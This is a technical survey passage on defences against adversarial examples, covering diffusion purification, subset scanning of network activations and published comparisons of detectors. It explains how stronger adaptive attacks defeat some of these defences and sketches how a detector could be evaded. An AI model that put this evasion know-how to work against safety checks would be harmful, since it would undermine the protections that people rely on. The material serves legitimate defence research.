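Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise as DiffPure does never makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images easier to tell apart, and brings them together as the noise grows. Too much noise also destroys the image's content, so the defender has to compromise. Choosing ε_defend in PixelDefend involves the same compromise. Unlike DiffPure, PixelDefend limits how much each pixel can change and always produces the same output for a given input.

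Computing gradients through DiffPure takes a lot of memory, because an attacker normally has to store the diffusion model's intermediate values at every step. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. They gave these gradients to AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 70.64% on 512 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same type, without extra training data, scored 65.24%.

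They also compared DiffPure with older purifiers using BPDA. PixelDefend had 95% clean accuracy and 9% under attack, the figures Athalye and colleagues had published, while DiffPure scored 81.40% under attack. Another of their experiments suggests that much of DiffPure's success comes from randomness. When they removed the noise deterministically, its accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%.

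### Re-evaluations of diffusion purification

Using BPDA to compare diffusion purifiers with PixelDefend was not entirely fair, because BPDA assumes that a purifier barely changes its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this assumption holds well for simple filters and JPEG compression. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, so BPDA's gradients are often wrong. A high score against BPDA therefore doesn't show that a diffusion purifier is more robust than PixelDefend.

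The adjoint method was also too weak. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, point out that its gradients are approximate. They saved the intermediate image after each denoising step and recomputed everything else as needed, which roughly doubles the running time but gives exact gradients with far less memory. *ADBM* (2024) had already used the same technique. Both papers averaged the gradient over many random runs so the attack wouldn't depend on a single draw of noise.

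These are the published accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The continuous and discrete versions differ in how they describe the gradual addition and removal of noise.

| Tested by | Purifier | Gradient through the purifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Continuous diffusion | BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Continuous diffusion | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
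| *ADBM* | Discrete diffusion, 100 steps | Exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Continuous diffusion | BPDA | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Continuous diffusion | Exact | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues | Discrete diffusion | Exact | 35.29% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the 45.83% alongside another estimate of 46.84%, and agrees that the early results overstated the benefit. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% for a ResNet-50, where Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93%, and 34% for a larger network, where the reported figure was 44.39%. Du and colleagues used only 100 images, so their figures are rough.

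Randomness complicates the measurements too, because the same adversarial image may fool the classifier after one purification and not after the next. In three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, Du and colleagues got accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% when they purified each image once. When they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each image, accuracy ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%. Their figures in the table use the 50-purification average.

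*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how easily a failed attack can make a defence look strong. The paper's first attack used gradients from a separate network trained to imitate a diffusion purifier. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy stayed at 69%, higher than without the attack, so the gradients were useless. A second attack used PGD on 64 images that the system had labelled correctly. After 100 iterations, the worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. The sample is too small for a precise comparison, but the result is consistent with the larger studies.

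Other kinds of purifier lose even more accuracy when attacks use exact gradients. Du and colleagues tested one that uses an energy-based model to score each image, then changes the image in 1,500 small, partly random steps to improve its score. Its accuracy was 49.80% against BPDA and 6.08% against an attack using exact gradients.

Diffusion purifiers kept 35% to 46% accuracy, compared with about 10% for PixelDefend at the same budget. Their accuracy was still well below the 65.24% of the adversarially trained network that DiffPure had appeared to beat.

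## Subset scanning: searching a network's activations for unusual groups of nodes

Feature squeezing, MagNet and PixelDefend use the image itself or the classifier's final prediction to detect an attack, while subset scanning uses the activations inside a network as it processes the input. An attack may push many activations slightly above their usual values without making any single one stand out, so the detector searches for the group of nodes whose activations are most unusual together.

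Suppose a layer has 1,000 nodes, and an attack pushes 40 of them into the top 2% of their usual values. On a clean image, about 20 nodes reach their own top 2% by chance, so none of the 40 stands out by itself. The average over the whole layer hardly changes, from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. But about 59 nodes are now in their top 2% instead of 20, which would be very unlikely by chance if the nodes varied independently.

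Subset scanning comes from a branch of statistics that looks for unusual groups in data, such as clusters of events on a map. *Deep Mining* (Speakman, Cintas and colleagues, 2020) used it to search for groups of altered images and the nodes that respond to them. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) scanned one image at a time, which is simpler.

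### From activations to p-values

The defender first runs a set of clean images, called the background set, through a trained network and records the activation of every node in one layer. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image, each filter at each position counts as one node, so 16 filters on a 32 × 32 image give 16,384 nodes.

When a test image i arrives, the detector compares its activation at each node j with the activations of the M background images at the same node:

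$$p_{ij} = \frac{1 + \sum_{z=1}^{M} I(A_{zj} \ge A_{ij})}{M + 1}$$

Here A_ij is the test image's activation, A_zj is that of background image z, and I is 1 if the comparison in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Cintas and colleagues use 7,000 background images. If 69 of them activate a node at least as strongly as the test image does, p is 70/7,001, or about 0.01. If none does, p is 1/7,001, the smallest possible value.

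PixelDefend's detector ranks its inputs in much the same way, but it computes one p-value for the whole image, while subset scanning computes one for every node. In subset scanning, a small p-value means an unusually high activation. An unusually low activation gets a p-value close to 1, so the scan ignores it.

On clean images, a node's p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but tied activations prevent this. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces every negative activation with zero, so a node might output zero for 60% of clean images. Whenever a test image also produces a zero at that node, every background activation is at least as large, so the p-value is 1. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that this treatment of ties biases p-values upwards. Earlier work on subset scanning gave each activation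 a range of p-values, but Cintas and colleagues keep only the upper end for simplicity. The bias does little harm in a search for small p-values, because about 5% of clean images still get a p-value of 0.05 or less at the node in this example.

### Scoring a group of nodes

In a group of N nodes, a clean image should produce about αN p-values at or below any chosen level α. If it produces N_α of them, the Berk-Jones statistic measures how far the observed share, x = N_α/N, is from the expected share α:

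$$\phi(\alpha, N_\alpha, N) = N \left[ x \ln\frac{x}{\alpha} + (1 - x) \ln\frac{1 - x}{1 - \alpha} \right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, which MagNet's comparison of predictions is also based on. Here it is applied to two outcomes, a p-value at or below α and a p-value above α. It is zero when the observed share of p-values at or below α equals α. The scan searches only for groups with more small p-values than expected.

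Statisticians call this a non-parametric scan statistic, because it depends only on how activations rank and doesn't assume a particular distribution. This is useful in a neural network because a bell curve can describe activations badly. Cintas and colleagues found that the activations in some layers were highly skewed and sometimes had two peaks.

Suppose a layer has ten nodes, and a test image gives them the p-values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. At α = 0.05, four of the ten are at or below α, where chance predicts half a node on average. The score for all ten together is

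$$10 \left[ 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.05} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.95} \right] \approx 5.6$$

Now take only the four smallest and set α to 0.04. All four are at or below α, so x is 1, the second term vanishes, and the score is

$$4 \ln\frac{1}{0.04} \approx 12.9$$

Leaving out the six ordinary nodes more than doubles the score.

### Why sorting replaces the search

Ten nodes can form 1,023 groups. For 16,384 nodes, the number of groups has more than 4,900 digits, so no computer could score them all.

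Nearly all of those groups can be ruled out. In the example with α at 0.04, leaving out the node at 0.02 lowers the score from 12.9 to 9.7, because the group loses evidence. Adding the node at 0.30 lowers it to 10.4, because that node reduces the share of small p-values. The best group for a given α therefore contains exactly the nodes with p-values at or below α. As α rises, this group changes only when α reaches the next p-value.

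The detector can therefore sort the p-values, start with the smallest and add one node at a time. It scores each group with α set to the group's largest p-value, written α_k for a group of k nodes. Every p-value in the group is at or below α_k, so the score is k ln(1/α_k).

| Nodes in the group | Largest p-value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 12.9 |
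| 5 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The score peaks at four nodes and then drops sharply, because including the fifth node requires raising α from 0.04 to 0.30. Scoring only the J sorted groups is a shortcut called the linear-time subset scanning property. The result is exact because the best of these groups is guaranteed to be the best of all 2^J possible groups. The number of groups to score grows in proportion to J, and the time needed for sorting grows slightly faster.

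### From the best score to an alarm

Clean images also have a highest-scoring group. Suppose the ten p-values are evenly spread, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The four smallest still score 4 ln(1/0.4), or about 3.7. For J evenly spread p-values, the best score is about J/e, so it grows with the size of the layer and is roughly 6,000 for a layer of 16,384 nodes.

To interpret a score, the defender needs to compare it with the scores of clean images on the same layer. One way is to scan clean images that aren't in the background set and flag any input that scores higher than 95% of them, which should give a false positive rate of about 5%. Comparing with real images is safer than calculating a probability from the formula, because neighbouring nodes receive input from overlapping patches of the image and their activations tend to rise and fall together.

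The score favours large groups. When p-values are evenly spread, the highest-scoring group consists of the most active 37% of the nodes. In the earlier example of a 1,000-node layer where an attack pushes 40 nodes into their top 2%, a clean image would score about 368 and the attacked image about 396, a difference of less than 8%. The highest-scoring group on the attacked image would contain about 350 nodes, most of them unaffected by the attack.

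A defender can avoid this by ignoring every p-value above a ceiling, α_max. With a ceiling of 0.02, the same two images would score about 78 and 232. A low ceiling suits attacks that strongly affect a few nodes, while a high one suits attacks that slightly affect much of the layer. Cintas and colleagues include α_max in their algorithm but don't give the value they used.

### Scanning an autoencoder

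Cintas and colleagues scanned the activations of an autoencoder, not those of the target classifier. They attacked ordinary image classifiers and then gave the altered images to the autoencoder, so the attacks were static. The classifiers were 99.2% accurate on MNIST, 92.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 90.3% on CIFAR-10.

The autoencoders are small, with 4,385 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 52,975 for CIFAR-10. The encoder has three convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small area. The decoder has four convolutional layers, with layers between them that enlarge the image again. Cintas and colleagues scanned each layer separately.

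For each dataset, they used 7,000 of the 10,000 validation images as the background set. The other 3,000 provided 1,500 clean test images and 1,500 attacked ones. The attacks were all untargeted:

- FGSM and BIM had an L∞ budget of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 2.6 of the 255 steps.
- DeepFool used its standard settings, with 100 iterations.
- HopSkipJump saw only the classifier's predicted labels. It finds a point on the boundary between two classes by repeatedly halving a distance, estimates which direction leads across the boundary and moves that way.

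The table gives the AUC for a selection of layers. The BIM results were within 0.05 of the FGSM results in every layer.

| Layer | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool | Fashion-MNIST, HopSkipJump | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, DeepFool | MNIST, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.859 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| First pooling | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.861 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 |
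| Second convolution | 0.530 | 0.686 | 0.515 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| Third convolution | 0.507 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.384 | 0.443 | 0.617 |
| Fifth convolution | 0.419 | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.228 | 0.193 | 0.161 |
| Last convolution | 0.597 | 0.506 | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.848 | 0.882 |

Detection was excellent in the first two layers and poor almost everywhere else. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell nearly to chance by the second convolution. Cintas and colleagues explain that the middle of an autoencoder maps a new image onto the patterns it learned from normal images, so attacked and clean images look alike there.

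That explains an AUC near 0.5, but not one of 0.161, which means that attacked images usually scored lower than clean ones. A detector that flagged low scores in that layer would have had an AUC of 0.839. The attack evidently left a trace there, perhaps by lowering activations instead of raising them, but a scan for high activations ranks the images in the wrong order. A defender without any adversarial examples wouldn't know which layers' scores to reverse.

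The near-perfect MNIST results also call for some caution. Cintas and colleagues say the attacked set contains only images that fooled the classifier, but an FGSM budget of 0.01 is tiny for MNIST. In Meng and Chen's tests of MagNet, an undefended classifier still correctly labelled 91.1% of images attacked with that budget. Cintas and colleagues don't report their attacks' success rates, so it isn't clear how they obtained 1,500 successful adversarial images from the 3,000 images they had left.

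### What the first layers may be detecting

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have a black background, so a node that takes its input from a corner of the image will have almost the same activation on every clean image. If an attack brightens that corner by even 0.01 and the activation rises slightly, it exceeds all 7,000 activations from clean images, and the node gets the smallest possible p-value. A few hundred such nodes would make an attacked image easy to detect.

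Scanning the first layers probably works so well in large part because attacks disturb the blank background of an image. When Cintas and colleagues mapped the unusual pixels in images attacked with BIM, the pixels responsible for the detection lay outside the outline of the object. They didn't test images with harmless random noise of the same size, which would also disturb the background. The detector may therefore be finding noise in general, as PixelDefend's detector did when Song and colleagues gave it noisy but correctly classified photographs.

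Photographs rarely have such a uniform background, and the CIFAR-10 results are weaker. Cintas and colleagues tested only FGSM on that dataset, with perturbation limits from 0.10 to 0.30. The AUC was 0.997 at 0.30 but only 0.755 at 0.10. Even 0.10, the smallest limit tested, is about 26 on the 0-to-255 scale, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8.

Cintas and colleagues also tested autoencoders trained on contaminated data. For Fashion-MNIST, the first pooling layer's AUC against BIM fell from 0.972 to 0.928 when BIM images made up 1% of the training set, and to 0.850 when they made up 9%. The detector therefore kept some power even at 9%, although that much contamination would be hard to overlook.

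### Scanning reconstruction errors

The same search works on any set of numbers with a normal range. In a second version of the detector, Cintas and colleagues replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction error at each pixel. They convert each error to a p-value by comparing it with the errors at the same pixel in the background images, then search for the most unusual group of pixels.

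MagNet also uses reconstruction error, but it combines the errors at all the pixels into one number. An attack that disturbs only some of the pixels might hardly affect that total. At a budget of 0.01 for FGSM and BIM, scanning the pixels gave these AUCs:

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.698 | 0.998 |
| FGSM | 0.672 | 0.983 |
| DeepFool | 0.599 | 0.992 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.956 | 0.999 |

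Scanning the reconstruction error worked better than averaging it in all eight cases. It was usually worse than scanning the activations in the first layers, but it did better against HopSkipJump on Fashion-MNIST (0.956 compared with 0.861).

Cintas and colleagues suggest that the detector does worse on Fashion-MNIST because the autoencoder copies those images less well, with a loss of 0.284 compared with 0.095 on MNIST. Large errors on clean images would make it harder to notice the errors an attack adds. But the two losses aren't directly comparable, because the autoencoders were trained with binary cross-entropy, which is zero for a perfect copy of a black or white pixel but 0.69 for a perfect copy of a mid-grey one. Clothing images have many more grey pixels than handwritten digits, so some of the difference would remain even if both autoencoders were perfect.

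The table below compares how well the two versions detect FGSM attacks at different perturbation budgets. Each cell gives the AUC for activations, then the AUC for reconstruction errors.

| FGSM budget | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.974, 0.672 | 1.0, 0.983 | Not tested |
| 0.10 | 0.998, 0.984 | 1.0, 0.999 | 0.755, 0.600 |
| 0.15 | 0.999, 0.995 | 1.0, 0.999 | 0.903, 0.710 |
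| 0.20 | 0.999, 0.998 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.971, 0.813 |
| 0.25 | 0.999, 0.999 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.993, 0.889 |
| 0.30 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.997, 0.935 |

Each reconstruction error belongs to a pixel, so a person can see which parts of the image the detector flagged as unusual. A group of nodes in a hidden layer is much harder to interpret.

### Scanning several inputs together

A defender who receives many inputs can also search for a group of images that are unusual in the same way. *Deep Mining* describes a search for a subset of inputs and a subset of nodes where activations are higher than expected. Speakman and colleagues tested this on a 20-layer ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10, using targeted BIM to alter images. The detector became more powerful as the share of altered images in the test set grew.

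A pattern too weak to notice in one image can become obvious when many images share it. If a node has a p-value of 0.05 on one image, it scores ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If it has that p-value on each of ten images, the score is about 30.

The search is harder because the detector must choose both the images and the nodes. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, describe a procedure that alternates between the two. Suppose four images give three nodes these p-values:

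| | Node A | Node B | Node C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Image 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Image 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Image 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

With α = 0.05, the search starts with node A alone. Images 1, 2 and 4 have p-values at or below α at that node, so they form the best group, with a score of 3 ln(1/0.05), or 9.0. The search then keeps those three images and chooses the nodes again. Node B's p-values for these images are also at or below α, so adding it raises the score to 18.0. Choosing the images again for nodes A and B gives the same three, and the search stops. Image 1 alone would have scored only 6.0.

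Each step uses the sorting shortcut, ranking images or nodes by their share of p-values below α. The full procedure also tries many values of α. Unlike the scan of a single image, it can miss the highest-scoring group. If the search had started with node C, it would have chosen image 3 and stopped there with a score of 3.0 at the same α. The procedure therefore starts from many random choices and keeps the highest-scoring result.

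In the 2021 paper's group tests, the AUC measures how well the detector distinguishes a set that contains some fake images from a set that contains none. A high AUC doesn't mean that the detector can identify which images are fake, and the paper measures that ability separately. Group scanning also offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one altered image to get through.

The publication status of *Deep Mining* is unclear. One online index of machine-learning papers lists it under ICLR 2020, but the conference's own list of papers doesn't include it.

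### Generated images and other uses

The 2021 paper applies group scanning to images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). Its detector, SubsetGAN, scans either the GAN's own network for distinguishing real images from generated ones, or a separate classifier trained to recognise fakes. The premise is that a GAN leaves a faint but consistent trace in the activations across many of its images. According to the paper, SubsetGAN had consistently higher detection power than existing methods on images from three GANs.

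SubsetGAN can use Berk-Jones or another statistic called Higher Criticism:

$$\phi_{HC} = \frac{|x - \alpha|}{\sqrt{\alpha (1 - \alpha) / N}}$$

As before, x is the observed share of small p-values. The formula divides the difference between x and the expected share α by the standard deviation that chance would produce. Higher Criticism tends to select small groups with extreme p-values. In the earlier example with ten p-values, the single node at 0.01 scores 9.95 and the four smallest together score 9.80, so Higher Criticism picks one node, while Berk-Jones picks four.

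Researchers have also used subset scanning to look for adversarial patches in networks that estimate motion, to study photographs of skin conditions and to detect false statements from the activations of language models. The work on language models searches for both unusually high and unusually low activations, so it no longer misses the low ones.

### Speech recognition

In the clearest test outside images, Akinwande, Cintas and colleagues (2020) scanned speech recognition networks while they processed altered recordings (*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*). An attacker adds a faint sound to a recording so that the system transcribes a phrase the attacker chose, such as "call the doorman" instead of "call the doctor". The altered waveform can be 99.9% similar to the original.

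Akinwande and colleagues attacked two systems, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. For DeepSpeech, they used an audio version of the CW attack on recordings from the Common Voice and LibriSpeech collections. For Lingvo, they used a newer attack that hides the added sound at frequencies where the original recording masks it from human ears. Each test used 300 to 800 background recordings, 100 or 200 clean ones and 90 or 100 altered ones.

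They scanned four layers in each system. The table lists the layers in the paper's order, and Lingvo's layers don't correspond to DeepSpeech's.

| Layer | DeepSpeech, Common Voice | DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | Lingvo, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.568 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.527 | 0.479 |

The AUC of 0.98 in the abstract is the best of these twelve results. The third DeepSpeech layer worked well on both collections, which suggests that a layer that works on one set of recordings may also work on others. But Akinwande and colleagues identified it by testing against the attack, and they leave the choice of layer to future work. A defender who chose the second layer would have had an AUC of 0.038 on LibriSpeech, meaning that the detector almost always scored altered recordings as less suspicious than clean ones.

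In the Common Voice test, the clean recordings came from the training set and the altered ones from the test set, so the detector could have picked up differences between the two sets. Those differences can't fully explain the high AUC, because it was just as high on LibriSpeech, where all the recordings came from one test set.

On Lingvo, the best AUC was only 0.755. Because both the system and the attack changed, it is unclear whether the newer attack is harder to detect or Lingvo is harder to scan.

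Longer recordings produce more activations, so Akinwande and colleagues cut each recording's activations to the length of the shortest recording's. They argue that this does no harm because both attacks alter the entire recording, and they found little difference when they kept other segments. An attacker who altered only one word in a long recording might place the change in a part that the detector discards.

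They also set α_max to 0.5 in every test, which is too high to exclude the large groups of nodes that even clean inputs produce. They suggest tuning it could improve detection.

### The clean reference set

Subset scanning doesn't need adversarial examples or a retrained network, but it depends heavily on the background set. If a hospital collects its background images with one scanner and later buys another, every image from the new scanner may look unusual at many nodes. Altered inputs in the background set could instead make similar attacks look normal. Cintas and colleagues tested such contamination only in the autoencoder's training data.

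The size of the background set limits how unusual a node can appear. With 300 background recordings, as in the Lingvo test, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, or about 0.0033. With 7,000 background images, it is about 0.00014.

A larger background set takes more memory because the detector stores every node's activation for each background input. A layer of 16,384 nodes and 7,000 images requires about 115 million numbers, or roughly 460 megabytes at four bytes each. The best DeepSpeech layer in the Common Voice test has 327,680 nodes, so even 800 recordings take about a gigabyte. Looking up a p-value is quick. If the detector sorts each node's background activations, it needs only about 13 comparisons to rank a new value among 7,000.

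### An adaptive attack on paper

Neither Akinwande and colleagues nor Cintas and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, so the resistance of subset scanning to one is untested, which is not the same as robust. Akinwande and colleagues do describe what such an attack might look like. The attacker would search for a change δ to the recording x that minimises

$$\ell(f(x + \delta), y) + c \, \lVert \delta \rVert + \sum_{l} \sum_{j} \big( SS(x) - SS(x + \delta) \big)$$

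The first term measures how far the transcription is from the attacker's phrase y, and the second keeps the change small. SS is the subset scanning score, which the formula sums over the layers l and the candidate groups j. As printed, the last term rewards the attacker for making the altered recording look more suspicious, so Akinwande and colleagues presumably meant to subtract the scores in the opposite order.

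They expect this attack to be very slow because it must account for every layer and every candidate group. The attack they used on Lingvo already took about ten hours per recording on a machine with two graphics cards. They add that a defender could choose α_max at random, so the attacker would have to prepare for many possible values.

These obstacles seem smaller on closer inspection. The attacker only has to deal with the layers the defender scans, and doesn't need to treat each candidate group separately, because every group has an ordinary score if the sorted p-values match those of a clean input. The p-values come from counting, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, but attackers got around the same problem in feature squeezing's rounding step by leaving that step out of the gradient calculation. A random α_max resembles the random cutoff that Xu and colleagues added to feature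 squeezing, and an attacker who prepared for three cutoffs regained much of the success lost to that randomness.

We can also infer little about images from the ten-hour estimate. An attack on Cintas and colleagues' MNIST detector would require computing gradients through an autoencoder with only 4,385 parameters, which takes very little time. If the detector relies on the blank background as much as it seems to, an attacker could start with an even simpler method, leaving the black pixels unchanged.

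## How the reported results compare

The four original papers measured different things, so their best-known figures are hard to compare. The table below covers their main tests on images. Its L∞ budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale and apply to CIFAR-10, the only dataset all four papers used.

| | Feature squeezing | MagNet | PixelDefend | Subset scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Successful attacks flagged | Attacked images flagged or labelled correctly | Attacked images labelled correctly after purification | AUC |
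| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Attacks | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA, CW | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, CW | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, CW | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, HopSkipJump (only FGSM on CIFAR-10) |
| L∞ budgets | FGSM 4, BIM 2 | FGSM 6 and 13, BIM 3 and 6 | 2, 8 and 16 | 26 to 77 |
| False positive rate | 4.0% to 8.3% | Limit of 0.1% to 1% per detector | None, because it rejects nothing | All possible rates |
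| What the attacker knows | The classifier, not the squeezing | The classifier, not MagNet | The classifier, not the purifier | The classifier or only its labels, not the scan |
| CIFAR-10 result | 84.53% | 76.3% to 100% | 46% on a plain ResNet at a budget of 8 | 0.755 to 0.997 |

The methods can't be meaningfully ranked by the last row because its figures are measured differently. MagNet's figure counts attacked images that never fooled the classifier as successes, while feature squeezing's leaves them out. PixelDefend's 46% is its accuracy against the most damaging attack, whereas feature squeezing's 84.53% is an average over eleven attacks and drops to 20.8% for the worst one.

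The 84.53% average depends on the choice of attacks, more than half of which were versions of CW. It would fall to about 68% if FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and CW were given equal weight.

Two of the published results are a little easier to compare. Uesato and colleagues' PixelCNN detected 99.7% of PGD images at a budget of 8, with a false positive rate of 1%. Feature squeezing detected 55.0% of images from BIM, a very similar attack, at a budget of 2, with a false positive rate of 4.9%. Each budget suited the detector tested on it, because larger changes make an image less probable under the PixelCNN and smaller changes are easier for feature squeezing to remove. The PixelCNN still did much better, though it probably also rejects many harmless noisy photographs.

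*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* converts published detection rates into ratings of up to five stars instead of comparing the percentages, because the original tests used different classifiers, datasets and attacks. The stars avoid false precision but are still based on those tests. The review labels MagNet and PixelDefend "circumventable" but not feature squeezing, even though He and colleagues had defeated it in 2017, and Sharma and Chen had done so in 2018.

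### Feature squeezing and MagNet's detectors

Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing and MagNet on the same classifiers and adversarial images. They set up MagNet's detectors as Meng and Chen had described, then raised feature squeezing's thresholds until both methods had the same false positive rate.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of both methods | 0.40% | 1.28% |
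| Successful attacks detected, feature squeezing | 78.75% | 61.88% |
| Successful attacks detected, MagNet | 95.61% | 50.46% |
| All attacks detected, feature squeezing | 69.08% | 60.87% |
| All attacks detected, MagNet | 91.77% | 50.36% |

Neither MagNet nor feature squeezing is the better detector in general, since MagNet led by about 17 percentage points on MNIST and feature squeezing led by about 11 on CIFAR-10.

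Based on the percentages, about 65 of the MNIST attacks in the test failed to fool the classifier. MagNet flagged about 43 of these and feature squeezing only about three. On MNIST, MagNet's detectors examine only the image, so they can detect an alteration whether or not it fools the classifier. Feature squeezing looks for a change in the prediction, which a failed attack may not produce. Xu and colleagues point out that flagging failed attacks can expose an attacker who is still searching for an image that works.

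The test left out MagNet's reformer, so the 50.46% understates how well the whole defence protects a classifier against static attacks.

The result also depends on the false positive rate. Feature squeezing detected 84.53% of successful CIFAR-10 attacks at a false positive rate of 4.93%, and reducing that rate to 1.28% lowered its detection rate by more than 22 percentage points. Xu and colleagues didn't loosen MagNet's thresholds to see how many more attacks it would detect at 4.93%, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at that rate.

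Even the false positive rates are roughly matched, because each test set had only about 500 legitimate images. The 0.40% rate on MNIST is two false alarms, and the 1.28% rate on CIFAR-10 is seven. With two false alarms in 500 images, the true MNIST rate could plausibly be between about 0.05% and 1.4%.

There were so few adversarial images because the attacks are slow. At the speeds Xu and colleagues report, running all eleven attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images takes about 36 hours. But legitimate images need no attack, so using many more of them would have made the false positive rates more precise with little extra computation.

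### Feature squeezing and PixelDefend

Song and colleagues used feature squeezing to repair images, not to detect attacks. For CIFAR-10, they rounded the colours to 32 levels, applied a 2 × 2 median filter and gave the result to the classifier, without comparing its predictions before and after squeezing. Xu and colleagues had advised against using squeezing on its own in this way.

The table gives the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8.

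| Defence | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 87% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Feature squeezing | 84% | 82% | 20% | 0% | 75% | 78% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 83% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |
| FGSM training and feature squeezing | 86% | 84% | 67% | 2% | 85% | 83% |
| FGSM training and PixelDefend | 88% | 86% | 68% | 69% | 85% | 84% |

PixelDefend's lead over feature squeezing comes mostly from FGSM and BIM, which use the whole budget. The two defences tied against CW, although squeezing is far simpler. On the network with FGSM adversarial training, they were within two percentage points in every column except BIM, where PixelDefend scored 69% and feature squeezing 2%. The text of the PixelDefend paper gives 2% for feature squeezing, but its table gives 0% for squeezing alone.

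PixelDefend also scored much higher than feature squeezing against BIM at a budget of 2 (71% versus 13%). The gap against BIM was smaller on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 8 (83% versus 56%).

The squeezing detector could still have detected some BIM images despite the 0% accuracy. Suppose the classifier labels an attacked picture of a horse "frog" and its squeezed copy "deer". Squeezing has failed to repair the image, but the detector would still catch the attack because the labels differ. If both labels were "frog", the detector would probably miss it. Song and colleagues didn't measure how often each case occurred or compare the squeezing detector with their own p-value detector.

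Feature squeezing also restored much less accuracy on BIM images in Song and colleagues' tests than in Xu and colleagues' original ones. Both groups used a perturbation budget of about 2 and a median filter of the same size. The filter raised the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' DenseNet from 8% to 56%. Song and colleagues added rounding, but their ResNet's accuracy rose only from 10% to 13%. Xu and colleagues used only 100 images, but such a large gap between the two classifiers suggests that a baseline's score depends heavily on the network it protects.

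Squeezing does much better as a repair method on MNIST. Xu and colleagues reported 93.03% accuracy for 1-bit rounding and 92.38% for FGSM adversarial training on all 10,000 test images, at a perturbation of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was more accurate than rounding at perturbation sizes of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, which is larger than the 0.3 used in training, its accuracy fell to 14.84%, while rounding alone had an accuracy of 87.60% and the two combined had 94.21%.

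### Subset scanning and its rivals

Cintas and colleagues compared subset scanning with Defense-GAN and with two simpler ways to use an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but not with feature squeezing, MagNet or PixelDefend.

The Defense-GAN detector measures the mean squared difference between an image and the closest image its generator can make. The table gives this detector's AUC against FGSM, then how much higher the AUC is for subset scanning in the autoencoder's first convolutional layer. The perturbation budgets are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

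| FGSM budget | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.353, lead 0.621 | 0.234, lead 0.766 | Not tested |
| 0.10 | 0.775, lead 0.223 | 0.914, lead 0.086 | 0.410, lead 0.345 |
| 0.15 | 0.884, lead 0.115 | 0.975, lead 0.025 | 0.425, lead 0.478 |
| 0.20 | 0.940, lead 0.059 | 0.989, lead 0.011 | 0.435, lead 0.536 |
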